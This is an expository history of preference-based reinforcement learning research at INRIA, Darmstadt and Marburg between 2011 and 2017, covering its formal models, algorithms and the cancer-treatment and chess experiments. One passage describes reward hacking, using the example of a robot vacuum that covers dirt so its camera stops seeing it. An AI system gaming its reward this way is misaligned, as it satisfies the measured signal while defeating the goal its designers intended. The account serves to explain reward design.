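# Preference-based reinforcement learning at Darmstadt, Paderborn and INRIA, 2011 to 2017

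## What preference-based reinforcement learning is and who worked on it

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from comparisons. A person watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and the program learns what to aim for from many such choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program aims for a numerical reward, and somebody has to specify beforehand how much reward each situation earns. Between 2011 and 2017, a few research groups in France and Germany worked on methods that don't need this predefined reward. Akrour (2024), a member of one of these groups, writes in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that PbRL is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a newer name that people mostly use for training large language models.

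### States, actions, rewards and returns

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) simulated a small robot with eight infra-red sensors and two motors. The robot had to cross a maze and reach a green zone at the far end. Its state is where it stands and which way it faces at one moment. An action is what it does next, here a pair of motor speeds. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here it was a neural network with 121 adjustable weights that converted sensor readings into motor speeds. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which in the maze lasted 2,000 steps.

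Most of the theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the learner can tell which state it is in. The second assumption fails in the maze because the robot's sensors reach 6 cm, so all places far from a wall look the same to it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning each state (or each action in a state) also carries a reward r. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

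J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for arriving in the green zone and 0 for everything else, and sets γ to 0.999. An ideal robot needs about 1,000 moves to get there, so its return is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A robot that takes 1,900 moves gets about 0.15. A robot that never arrives gets 0, whether it stopped just short of the zone or spent the whole run turning on the spot.

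### Why a reward can be hard to write

Those zeros are a practical problem because nearly every untrained policy earns one, so the learner cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Designers usually address this with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress along the way. In a maze, the obvious measure of progress is distance to the goal, but a robot rewarded for reducing that distance may drive into a dead end and stay there. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists the balance between stating the goal and guiding the learner towards it as one of four main difficulties of reward design.

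Another of the four is reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the job. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera no longer shows any dirt, so it may simply cover the dirt up. They also list tasks with several goals, where the designer has to set the trade-off between the goals without knowing what it should be, and tasks with an outcome so bad that no finite penalty seems right. The standard example of the last kind comes from medicine. In a published model of cancer treatment, the learner received a reward of −60 if the patient died. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, cited that −60 as a striking example of how arbitrary such numbers can be. An infinite penalty would better reflect how bad the outcome is, but the standard algorithms break down on it.

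The exact reward values matter because a learner optimizes whatever rewards it is given. Small changes in the relative size of two rewards can produce very different behaviour, so in practice designers tune them by trial and error until the robot does what they intended. In doing so, they judge its behaviour by eye and turn their judgements into numbers, whereas PbRL learns from the judgements directly.

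### Comparisons, demonstrations and ratings

Formally, Wirth and colleagues keep the states, the actions and the rules of the environment but replace the reward with a probability, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), that the evaluator (the person who compares trajectories) prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. The learner is given only a list of the evaluator's answers, not ρ itself. It must find a policy that makes the preferred trajectories likely and the rejected ones unlikely.

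The evaluator can also compare two states, or two actions available in the same state. Comparing actions is harder than comparing two complete maze runs, because the evaluator has to foresee what each action leads to instead of seeing it. But when the evaluator compares complete runs, the algorithm has to work out which of 2,000 steps made one run better, a problem known as credit assignment.

Each comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information, because it shows which of two runs was better but not by how much. People also tire of making comparisons. Akrour and colleagues wanted a competent policy after somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, and that limit shaped much of what the groups built.

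Demonstrations give more information than preferences. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task, and the program looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative it can construct. A demonstration therefore implies many comparisons, all in its favour. But the expert has to be able to do the task with something like the robot's own sensors and motors, and the usual versions of the method also need informative descriptions of each state, such as a car's speed or whether it has left the road. PbRL only needs somebody who can recognize a better attempt, and because the robot produced the attempts itself, it is always physically able to perform them.

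Wirth and colleagues go further and claim that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert's demonstrations, because all the trajectories come from the expert and the program cannot ask about new ones. This seems too strong, since a reward inferred from clumsy driving could still lead to better driving, and they cite methods that allow for imperfect demonstrations. Still, a program that can show the evaluator something new can find out whether the evaluator likes it.

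Numerical ratings are closer to comparisons. In 2014, Christian Daniel and colleagues had a person score each trajectory. A ranking can be derived from scores but not the reverse, so in principle scores give the learner more information. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can provide this extra information reliably, though they had little evidence. In 2015, Kupcsik and colleagues trained a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person and let that person mix comparisons with marks from 1 to 10. The mixture seemed to work better, but Wirth and colleagues wanted more experiments with human subjects before drawing a conclusion.

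### The Bradley-Terry model

People also contradict themselves, especially when two runs are nearly as good as each other. A learner therefore needs a rule that links the quality of two behaviours to the chance that the evaluator prefers one of them. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the early 1950s, is the most common such rule according to Akrour. Let U be a utility function, that is, a learned score for trajectories. Then

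P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp U(τ₁) / [exp U(τ₁) + exp U(τ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)]))

If one maze run has a utility of 3 and another a utility of 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The evaluator should pick the better run about 73 times in 100. The chance is 0.5 when the utilities are equal and 0.95 when they differ by 3. Utilities of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

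To learn U, the program finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable under the formula. It does this by minimizing the sum of −ln P over all answers. If the evaluator picks the run with utility 3, that answer adds 0.31 to the sum. If she picks the other run, it adds 1.31, so changing the two scores can reduce the sum by more.

The European groups did not usually use the formula, however. The survey's table of loss functions lists the plain version with the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. The INRIA papers of 2011 and 2012 used a rule without probabilities, which applies a penalty unless the preferred trajectory scores higher by a fixed margin.

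### The groups and their motives

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked in TAO, a team near Paris that belonged jointly to INRIA (the French national institute for computer science), the research council CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. Their work was motivated by swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots act together. Symbrion, a European swarm robotics project, paid for Akrour's work on the 2011 paper. The project ran from 2008 to 2013, according to *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, 2013).

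Neither of the older methods, reward design and demonstration, works well for a swarm. People can describe what the whole swarm should achieve, but nobody knows what reward each robot should get. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant so that the colony does its job. Nor can a person take the place of one robot and demonstrate. Simulation helps little, because the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm and because robots of the same make differ slightly from one another. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) argue in *APRIL* that the expert can then only watch and rank behaviours. Their 2011 experiments, however, involved one or two robots rather than a swarm, and ran in a simulator for reproducibility, with a fixed rule standing in for the expert.

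German work on preference-based reinforcement learning grew out of preference learning, the study of how programs can learn rankings from comparisons. Johannes Fürnkranz, Christian Wirth and Sang-Hyeun Park were in the Knowledge Engineering group at TU Darmstadt. Eyke Hüllermeier and Weiwei Cheng were at Marburg, as was Róbert Busa-Fekete by 2013. Hüllermeier and Busa-Fekete later moved to Paderborn, so the earliest papers that people now associate with Paderborn came from Marburg.

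The Darmstadt and Marburg researchers wanted learners to accept whatever judgements a field already produces. In medical treatment, the reward of −60 was arbitrary, and a doctor may not want to add up several goals into one number. In games, a player can see by looking a few moves ahead that one move is better than another, long before anyone knows how much better. Annotated chess games contain many such judgements. Commentators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and positions on a scale from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black. These symbols rank moves and positions without giving them numerical values.

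TU Darmstadt also had a robotics group around Jan Peters, which included Gerhard Neumann and Christian Daniel. Its researchers came to human feedback from robot learning, and their work includes Daniel's use of trajectory ratings.

In 2011 and 2012, the groups pursued this work because they had tasks for which nobody could write a sensible reward. None of the reasons they gave concerned AI safety in the present sense, the worry that capable systems may pursue the wrong goals. The nearest thing to a safety argument is the passage on reward hacking in the 2017 survey, which cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. By then the main methods were several years old.

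The main dates are these:

- **5–9 September 2011.** The ECML PKDD conference, a European meeting on machine learning and data mining, takes place in Athens. Akrour and colleagues present their paper on learning policies from rankings there, and Cheng and colleagues present theirs on ranking actions.
- **2012.** The INRIA group publishes *APRIL*, and the journal *Machine Learning* prints an extended account of the German work, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*.
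- **23 September 2013.** The same conference, now in Prague, hosts a one-day workshop, ECML/PKDD's *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* (2013). Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz open it, Sebag gives the invited talk, and Wirth and Fürnkranz present a preliminary survey of the field.
- **2014.** Akrour finishes his doctorate at INRIA. He then moves to TU Darmstadt and spends more than six years there with Peters and Neumann.
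- **December 2017.** The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* publishes the joint survey by Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz, a year after they submitted it. Neumann has by now left for the University of Lincoln in England.

"School" is an outsider's label for these researchers. The ties in that list support it, especially the survey, in which the doctoral student from the INRIA project and the Darmstadt authors put their methods into one notation. The groups also read each other's work early. The 2012 INRIA paper explains how ranking policies differs from Cheng and colleagues' approach of ranking actions. But the announcement of the ECML/PKDD workshop described research on such alternatives to numerical reward, including comparisons, as "pursued in a rather disconnected manner". The field also extended beyond Europe, and the survey gives a good deal of space to American work, such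 as that of Aaron Wilson and colleagues in 2012 and Ashesh Jain and colleagues in 2013.

The groups also differed on whether a person's preferences reflect a hidden numerical score. Akrour and colleagues at INRIA in effect assumed that they do, since they learned a utility function and then searched for policies that scored well on it. The workshop announcement calls that assumption "already quite restrictive". If every trajectory has a score, any two trajectories are comparable, so a doctor who cannot rank a longer life with worse side effects against a shorter and easier one has no way to express that. An approach without this assumption is more general, but it lacks properties that standard reinforcement learning algorithms depend on.

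## Ranking actions and policies without numerical rewards

Cheng and colleagues (2011) and Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) argue that in many tasks the reward numbers are arbitrary yet affect what the agent learns, and that an ordering of outcomes would be enough. The Darmstadt and Marburg researchers built a learning algorithm that can handle incomparable trajectories and tested it in two case studies.

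### The argument against numerical rewards

Some tasks have a natural numerical reward. A program that controls lifts can minimize passengers' waiting time, and a robot learning to walk can maximize the distance it covers. Fürnkranz and colleagues object only to rewards whose values the designer has to make up. In robot soccer, a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. The −60 for a patient's death is arbitrary in the same way. Yet, as Fürnkranz and colleagues point out on a page about the project, it is easy to rank every treatment the patient survives above every fatal one.

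When a reward is an arbitrary number, different reasonable choices often lead to different behaviour. Suppose one treatment gives survivors an average reward of 40 and kills 10% of patients, while a gentler one gives survivors 25 and kills 5%. If death has a reward of −60, the first treatment scores 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 and the second scores 20.75, so the learner picks the deadlier treatment. If death has a reward of −300, the scores are 6 and 8.75, and it picks the gentler one. The reward of −60 comes from a model of chemotherapy that Zhao and colleagues published in 2009. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Zhao's group noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results.

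To act well, an agent only has to know which action is best, not the numerical value of each. Standard methods either learn all of these values or learn only the best action, which leaves the agent no second choice to explore. A ranking of the actions gives it alternatives to explore without requiring a value for each one.

A ranking of outcomes also ranks the actions if each action leads to one certain outcome. When chance plays a part, each action leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and a ranking of single outcomes is not enough to rank these distributions. Much of the formal framework is an attempt to solve this problem.

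### From trajectories to policies, actions and states

The framework starts from a relation τ ⪰ τ′, meaning that trajectory τ is at least as good as τ′. If the relation holds in only one direction, the evaluator strictly prefers one trajectory. If it holds in both, she is indifferent, and if it holds in neither, the two are incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference because a small improvement to one trajectory would break a tie, but might not help a doctor decide whether a smaller tumour is worth worse side effects.

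A policy can produce many trajectories, each with some probability. Because there are no numerical returns to average, Fürnkranz and colleagues compare these probabilities using stochastic dominance. If all outcomes lie on one scale, policy π dominates π′ when, for every level of quality, π is at least as likely as π′ to reach that level or better.

For outcomes that do not all lie on one scale, they adopt William Massey's 1987 generalization. Its simplest version compares, for every trajectory τ, how likely each policy is to produce a trajectory at least as good as τ. In their example with four outcomes, A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie between them but cannot be compared with each other.

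| | A | B | C | D | At least B | At least C | At least D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Policy π′ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"At least B" means B or D, since C is not ranked at or above B. Policy π has the higher probability in each of the last three columns, so it dominates the other policy.

The simple version can rank a treatment that kills half the patients above one that kills nobody. Let A be the patient's death, B a small tumour with bad side effects, C a larger tumour with mild ones, and D a small tumour with mild side effects. The first treatment gives half the patients A and half D, while the second gives half B and half C. Both reach "at least B" half the time and "at least C" half the time, but only the first ever reaches D, so it dominates. Adding a test for "at least B or at least C" would prevent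 this, because the second treatment always meets that condition and the first does so only half the time. Massey's theory allows such additional tests, but Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest the simple version as "one reasonable choice".

Given an order on policies, a policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it, and there may be many optimal policies. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. Removing the optimal policies and applying the same definitions to the rest gives the second-best actions, and repeating this gives the lower ranks.

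A state's rank similarly comes from the best trajectories that start in it, however improbable they are. A state from which a cure is barely possible therefore ranks as high as one from which a cure is certain.

Fürnkranz and colleagues left two problems open. They did not know when choosing the best-ranked action in every state produces the best overall policy. They also had no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which ordinary reinforcement learning uses to calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Their algorithm therefore runs each trial to the end and compares the results.

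### Preference-based policy iteration

The algorithm needs a simulator that it can start in any state it likes. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and a sample of states.
2. In each of these states, try every available action. Take the action once, then follow the current policy until the run ends. Do this several times, because chance makes the runs differ. These trial runs are rollouts.
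3. Compare the actions in pairs. If the rollouts after action a are clearly better than those after action b, record that a beats b in this state. If there is no clear difference, record nothing.
4. Train a label ranker on the records, so that it can order the actions in any state, including states outside the sample.
5. Let the new policy take the top-ranked action everywhere, and go back to step 2.

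The repetition matters because a rollout's outcome depends on both the action and everything the policy does afterwards. A good first move may look poor when random moves follow it, but judgements of actions become more accurate as the policy improves. The loop ends when the policy stops improving or after a fixed number of rounds, which was ten in the experiments.

Label ranking means learning to order a fixed set of options, in this case the actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues train a separate small model for each pair of actions, then rank the actions by their total votes across the models. Suppose a drug has three possible doses. For one patient, the votes are 0.7 for medium and 0.3 for low, 0.6 for low and 0.4 for high, and 0.8 for medium and 0.2 for high. The totals rank medium first with 1.5, then low with 0.9 and high with 0.6. Three actions need three models, but 17 need 136, so the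 researchers advise against the method for very large sets of actions.

Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published the original version of this loop in 2003, using a classifier instead of a label ranker. A classifier learns from examples of the correct answer, so their algorithm records a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. If two actions are equally good and both clearly beat the remaining seven, it discards the state, whereas a label ranker can use all 14 comparisons. The label ranker also turns comparisons into a policy without a reward model, as direct preference optimization did for language models in 2023.

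### Balancing a pole and driving out of a valley

The first case study used two standard simulated tasks to measure how much the additional comparisons help. In one, a cart has to keep a pole upright for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. In the other, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth. Both tasks have numerical rewards, and the algorithm derived its preferences from them. Without these rewards, the classifier could not have been tested.

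Fürnkranz and colleagues also divided the range of forces more finely, to give 5, 9 and 17 actions instead of 3. They compared the classifier, a label ranker that only saw comparisons involving the best action, and a label ranker that saw all the clear comparisons. For each version of each task, they ran every learner 750 times with different settings. The share of sampled states that yielded any training data was as follows for up to nine actions:

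| Task | Actions | Best action only | All clear comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the best success rate fell for the first two learners but stayed about the same for the third. The third also typically needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. The second learner also used a label ranker and still got worse, so the third's advantage must come from the additional comparisons. However, the tasks suited the method, because dividing the same range of forces more finely creates near-duplicate actions, which make a single best action hard to find.

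The researchers also tried comparing only two random actions in each state but visiting more states. The learner did about equally well for a given number of preferences, but it had to simulate more steps to get them. With five actions, running one set of rollouts for each action in a single state can produce ten comparisons, whereas testing two actions in each of five states takes ten sets and produces only five.

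### The cancer-treatment study

The second case study removed the numerical reward. In the simulation, a patient has a tumour of size Y and a level X of toxicity from the drug, and receives a dose D between 0 and 1 every month for six months. With the constants that Fürnkranz and colleagues used, the monthly changes are

ΔY = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

ΔX = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

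where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. Once the tumour has gone, it does not return. The risk of death depends on the sum of the two quantities, at a rate of exp(−4 + X + Y) per month. For a patient with a tumour of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, that comes to about a 13% chance of dying within a month if nothing changes.

A full dose takes 0.6 off the tumour and adds 0.6 to the toxicity. These terms cancel in the sum, so while the tumour lasts, the dose has no immediate effect on the risk of death. The risk falls substantially only if treatment eliminates the tumour and the dose is then reduced. Unlike a constant dose, a policy that depends on the patient's state can make that reduction.

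A fixed rule, rather than a doctor, compared the simulated treatments. If the patient survived one treatment and died under the other, the first was better. If the patient died under both, the two were incomparable. If the patient survived both, one treatment was better if it had a lower peak toxicity over the six months or a smaller tumour at the end, and was no worse on the other measure. Otherwise there was no preference. The rule therefore ranked death below every survival without assigning it a number. It still contained value judgements, such as using peak toxicity instead of average toxicity, but far fewer than the original reward function, which had 12 quantities.

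For training, the researchers generated 1,000 patients and allowed four doses, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. In each state, they compared every two doses using ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. They then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, comparing it with giving each of the four doses throughout and with choosing the dose at random.

More of the drug meant smaller tumours and higher toxicity, so no constant dose was better than another on both. A hospital could also compromise between doses by giving some patients one dose and some another. The learned policy did better than any such compromise, while random dosing did not. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate of the six policies, by a statistically significant margin. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment even when many pairs of outcomes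 have no ranking. It did not include a reward-based learner, so it does not show whether the agent learned a better treatment than it would have with the reward of −60.

### Learning from annotated chess games

None of these experiments involved human judgement. The Darmstadt group later obtained it from commentators' annotations of chess games. Policy iteration could not use the annotations directly, because it compares runs that it generates itself and because rollouts with a weak policy evaluate chess positions unreliably. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012) instead used comparisons from the annotations to learn a utility function, which a chess program needs to search ahead.

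Wirth and Fürnkranz used a commercial database of more than five million chess games, of which 86,767 had annotations. If a commentator had marked one move in a position as "!?" and an alternative as "??", the program recorded a preference for the first. This gave 190,143 usable preferences. Commentators directly contradicted each other in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Wirth and Fürnkranz then used the preferences to set the weights of 16 features, such as the difference in material and the safety of the king, in an existing chess engine, Cuckoo.

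The engine played better the more preferences it had learned from, but it remained much weaker than the original, which the engine's author had tuned by hand. The learned versions had Elo ratings between about 2,520 and 2,640, compared with 2,332 for a version with random weights and 2,966 for the original. At those ratings, the learned versions could expect to score roughly one point in ten games against the original. Agreement with the commentators was evidently a poor measure of playing strength, since the learned weights predicted which move the commentators preferred almost as well as the original weights did, at 65.1% and 66.2%.

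In a follow-up, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014), Wirth and Fürnkranz added the symbols for positions. These gave 5.05 million comparisons, and the engine learned much more from them than from the symbols for moves. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared positions only within the same game, because one commentator may mark an advantage as decisive where another would mark it as moderate. Training on a tenth of the games gave almost the same playing strength as training on all of them.

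In the follow-up, Wirth and Fürnkranz also gave a plausible explanation for the gap. They noticed that the learned versions undervalued the pieces themselves. Commentators annotate interesting positions and do not point out that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is in trouble, so a program that learns only from annotations may miss what every player takes for granted. Wirth and Fürnkranz tested this by adding artificial positions in which one side had an overwhelming advantage, and the results improved. The difficulty came from which comparisons people had chosen to make, so more annotations of the same sort would not have removed it.

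### Comparing whole policies by how often they win

The Marburg group also looked for a way to compare whole policies. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) starts from a search method that keeps a small population of policies, selects the best few, and varies them to create new ones. This method uses scores only to rank the policies, so comparisons could replace the scores without changing the rest of the method. It also handles continuous actions, such as any dose between 0 and 1.

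Their criterion is simple. Run each policy once and compare the two trajectories. Policy π beats π′ if

P(τ ≻ τ′) > P(τ′ ≻ τ)

where τ comes from π and τ′ from π′. To estimate these probabilities, they run each policy n times and compare every run of one with every run of the other, which gives n² pairings. An incomparable pair counts as half a win for each side. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate is off by less than √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For 100 runs of each policy and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.14. An observed win rate of 60% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 46% to 74%, so it does not settle which policy is better.

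The number of runs therefore has to depend on how close the contest is, and a racing algorithm adjusts it accordingly. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies*, had used one with numerical scores. All the candidates start the race, and each leaves as soon as the results show, with high probability, whether it belongs among the best. The version by Busa-Fekete and colleagues uses win rates instead. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the win rate's distance from 50%, so a true win rate of 5 in 9 needs about 50 times as many runs as one of 90%.

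On artificial data where both kinds of race apply, the preference-based race needed significantly fewer samples and was usually at least as accurate, although some refinements reduced its advantage. Busa-Fekete and colleagues then returned to cancer treatment, with slightly different constants, and this time included learners that used the reward of −60. They gave each method 10,000 training runs and repeated the procedure 100 times.

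Under the first set of constants, fewer than a fifth of the patients survived whatever the policy, so at least 64% of comparisons between two runs involved two deaths and gave no preference. Even so, both preference-based methods had higher survival rates than the reward-based ones during the first 4,000 training runs. When the researchers made the illness less deadly, the preference-based methods had the highest survival rates of all, but their total reward was no better than that of constant or random doses.

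Busa-Fekete and colleagues reasonably conclude that the reward did not express the real objective. Their result supports the claim that arbitrary numbers lead to the wrong behaviour. It is weaker evidence that learning from comparisons works better in general, because the comparison rule put survival first and the reward function did not. They did not try a larger penalty for death, which might have eliminated the difference in results.

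The method also needs too many comparisons for a person to make. Comparing 100 runs of one policy with 100 runs of another takes 10,000 comparisons. A program can make that many, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to answer some of the questions in place of a human expert.

### A risky treatment and a set of dice

Counting wins leaves out how much each win is worth. Suppose a new treatment leaves 60% of patients slightly better off than the standard treatment would and kills the other 40%, while the standard treatment kills nobody. The new treatment wins 60% of pairings, so it beats the standard one. But if g is the value of the small improvement and L is the loss from dying, the new treatment improves the average outcome only if 0.6g > 0.4L, which means the loss from dying must be less than 1.5 times the value of the improvement.

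The evaluator ranked death as the worst outcome in every comparison, but that priority is lost when the algorithm counts how often each treatment wins. This did little harm in the cancer simulations, because death was common enough to decide many of the pairings. Survival would affect the ranking less for treatments where few patients die. If only 1% of patients died under each treatment, a difference in survival would decide at most 2% of pairings, and toxicity and tumour size would decide the rest.

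Stochastic dominance avoids this error. The new treatment is more likely to give the better result but less likely to keep the patient alive, so neither treatment dominates. However, the 2012 algorithm did not apply dominance to its rollouts. It counted wins over ten pairs and tested whether the difference was significant. Six wins to four would not pass this test, but nine to one would, even if the nine wins were slight improvements and the one loss was a death.

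Another difficulty is that preferences between policies can form cycles. For example, three policies could be dice whose faces show 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7, with each number equally likely, and an evaluator could always prefer the higher number. The first die beats the second in 5 of the 9 possible pairings, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. There is therefore no best die, even though the evaluator ranks the numbers consistently. All three dice average 5, so a learner that maximized the average would treat them as equal.

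Because their criterion could produce cycles, Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow a remedy from voting theory and rank each policy by the number of rivals it beats. For the dice this gives a three-way tie, which is reasonable. They also prove that the race favors the Smith set, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. If the whole group fits among the selected policies, the race selects all of it with high probability. If not, the race selects only members of the group.

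The remedy makes the ranking depend on which other options are included. For example, a fourth option that always scores 4.5 would beat the first die two times in three and lose to each of the others two times in three. The second and third dice would then have two wins each and the first only one, so the first would drop below them, although the three dice have not changed.

An agent can also pick one of the three dice at random, with equal probability, and it then wins as often as it loses against each of them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some random mixture of policies exists that no other policy beats. Guaranteeing a single unbeaten policy requires a much stronger condition, which they admit is restrictive. A doctor following such a mixture would have to choose the patient's treatment at random.

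### Whether choice under risk needs numbers

The risky treatment example illustrates a general objection to relying on rankings. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as if she gave every outcome a number and maximized the average. A ranking of outcomes does not determine those numbers, so an agent that has only the ranking cannot always determine which gamble she would choose. For example, two people can both rank death below a moderate recovery and a moderate recovery below a full one, and still disagree about whether a 5% risk of death is worth taking for a full recovery.

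Fürnkranz and colleagues do not discuss the theorem, but their framework partly answers the objection. They describe the usual practice of turning trajectories into numbers and averaging them as "quite reductionistic", and they reject one of the theorem's conditions, that a person can compare any two options. Where all outcomes lie on one scale, dominance also needs no numbers, because a policy that dominates another has at least as high an average under every set of numbers that fits the ranking. The objection therefore fails when one policy dominates the other. When neither does, they treat the policies as incomparable, which accurately reflects the preferences the evaluator has given.

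The agent still has to act, however, so the label ranker orders all the actions in every state, including those the evaluator could not compare, and the agent uses the ranker's votes to select one. The policy therefore contains a trade-off between toxicity and tumour size that nobody chose, which results from how often each dose won in the rollouts.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own method suggests a different answer. They also started from comparisons, but of gambles instead of certain outcomes. Suppose a patient would accept at most a 5% risk of death in exchange for a full recovery instead of a moderate one. If a full recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, a moderate recovery must count as 0.95 for her. She should then prefer a moderate recovery to a treatment that offers a full recovery with probability 0.6 and death with probability 0.4, since that treatment is worth only 0.6. This method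 needs no invented value like the −60, but it does require asking the patient about risk. Neither the 2012 algorithm nor the race collects that information, since both use only judgments of which of two completed runs was better.

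## Learning a utility function from comparisons of whole behaviours

The INRIA group gave its robots a utility function to maximize, but learned that function from rankings. In Preference-based Policy Learning, which Akrour and colleagues published in 2011, a person ranks complete runs of a robot and the program searches for a utility function that reproduces her ranking. The program can then score runs she has never seen, so the robot can try many policies by itself and show her only the most promising ones.

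### The four steps

The method starts with two runs, which the evaluator puts in order. It then repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a new policy by running it once, for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The evaluator ranks this run against the earlier ones, which the program keeps in an archive.
3. The program learns a utility function from all the rankings so far.
4. The robot generates new policies, tries them out unobserved, and picks one to demonstrate next. It looks for a high utility but also gives some credit for behaving differently from the runs in the archive.

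In the maze described earlier, the robot made 70 unobserved trials for every run it demonstrated.

### Why the score depends on behaviour and not on parameters

Learning the score directly from the policy's parameters, such as the maze robot's 121 network weights, would be the simplest design, but a program cannot do this from a few dozen rankings. The evaluator judges the robot's behaviour, which depends erratically on the weights. A tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, which takes it to a different part of the maze. Different lists of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Reordering the ten neurons in the network's hidden layer changes the list of weights without changing any of the robot's movements, and there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

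Akrour and colleagues explained in 2012 that the method needs two descriptions of each policy. The robot runs the policy from its weights, and the program scores it from a description of the resulting behaviour.

### Describing a run by the robot's own log

The description of behaviour comes from the robot's log, which records eight sensor readings and two motor commands at every time step. The program groups similar records into clusters as they come in. If a new record differs from each existing cluster centre by more than a threshold ε in at least one of its ten numbers, it becomes the centre of a new cluster. Akrour and colleagues set ε to 0.45, which gave fewer than 1,000 clusters. They call each cluster a sensori-motor state. One such state might be "wall close on the left, driving straight ahead".

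A run then becomes a list of numbers μ, with one entry for each cluster:

μ[i] = (time steps with a record within ε of centre i) / (all time steps in the run)

If the robot spends 600 of its 2,000 steps driving forwards with nothing in range, the entry for that cluster is 0.3. When a later run reveals a new cluster, the earlier runs get a 0 for it, so the old rankings remain usable.

The program learns these features from the log. The designer chooses ε but does not tell the program which sensor patterns matter or supply measurements such as the distance to the goal. Akrour and colleagues reused the clusters in 2012 and pointed out that they require no domain knowledge, although Christiano, Leike and colleagues described the group's features as hand-coded in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

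The description doesn't record the order of events, so it cannot distinguish a robot that picks something up and then delivers it from one that makes the same motions in the opposite order. In the maze, it also omits the robot's position. None of the sensors could detect the green zone, so the program could not learn that being there is good, only which patterns of sensing and driving are common in runs that get far. Such a score may well be useless in a maze with a different layout.

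### Fitting the score to the ranking

The utility of a run is a weighted sum of its entries, U(μ) = w·μ = w[1]μ[1] + w[2]μ[2] + … Since the entries are shares of time, a weight works much like a reward for each time step the robot spends in that state. To find the weights, the program solves this problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·μᵢ − w·μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair in which the evaluator ranked run i above run j.

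The constraint requires the better run to score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack ξᵢⱼ is a pair's shortfall from that margin. If the better run scores only 0.4 more, the slack is 0.6, and if it scores 0.4 less, the slack is 1.4. The constant C, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. A pair whose gap is at least 1 adds no penalty, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a wider gap always reduces the loss a little further.

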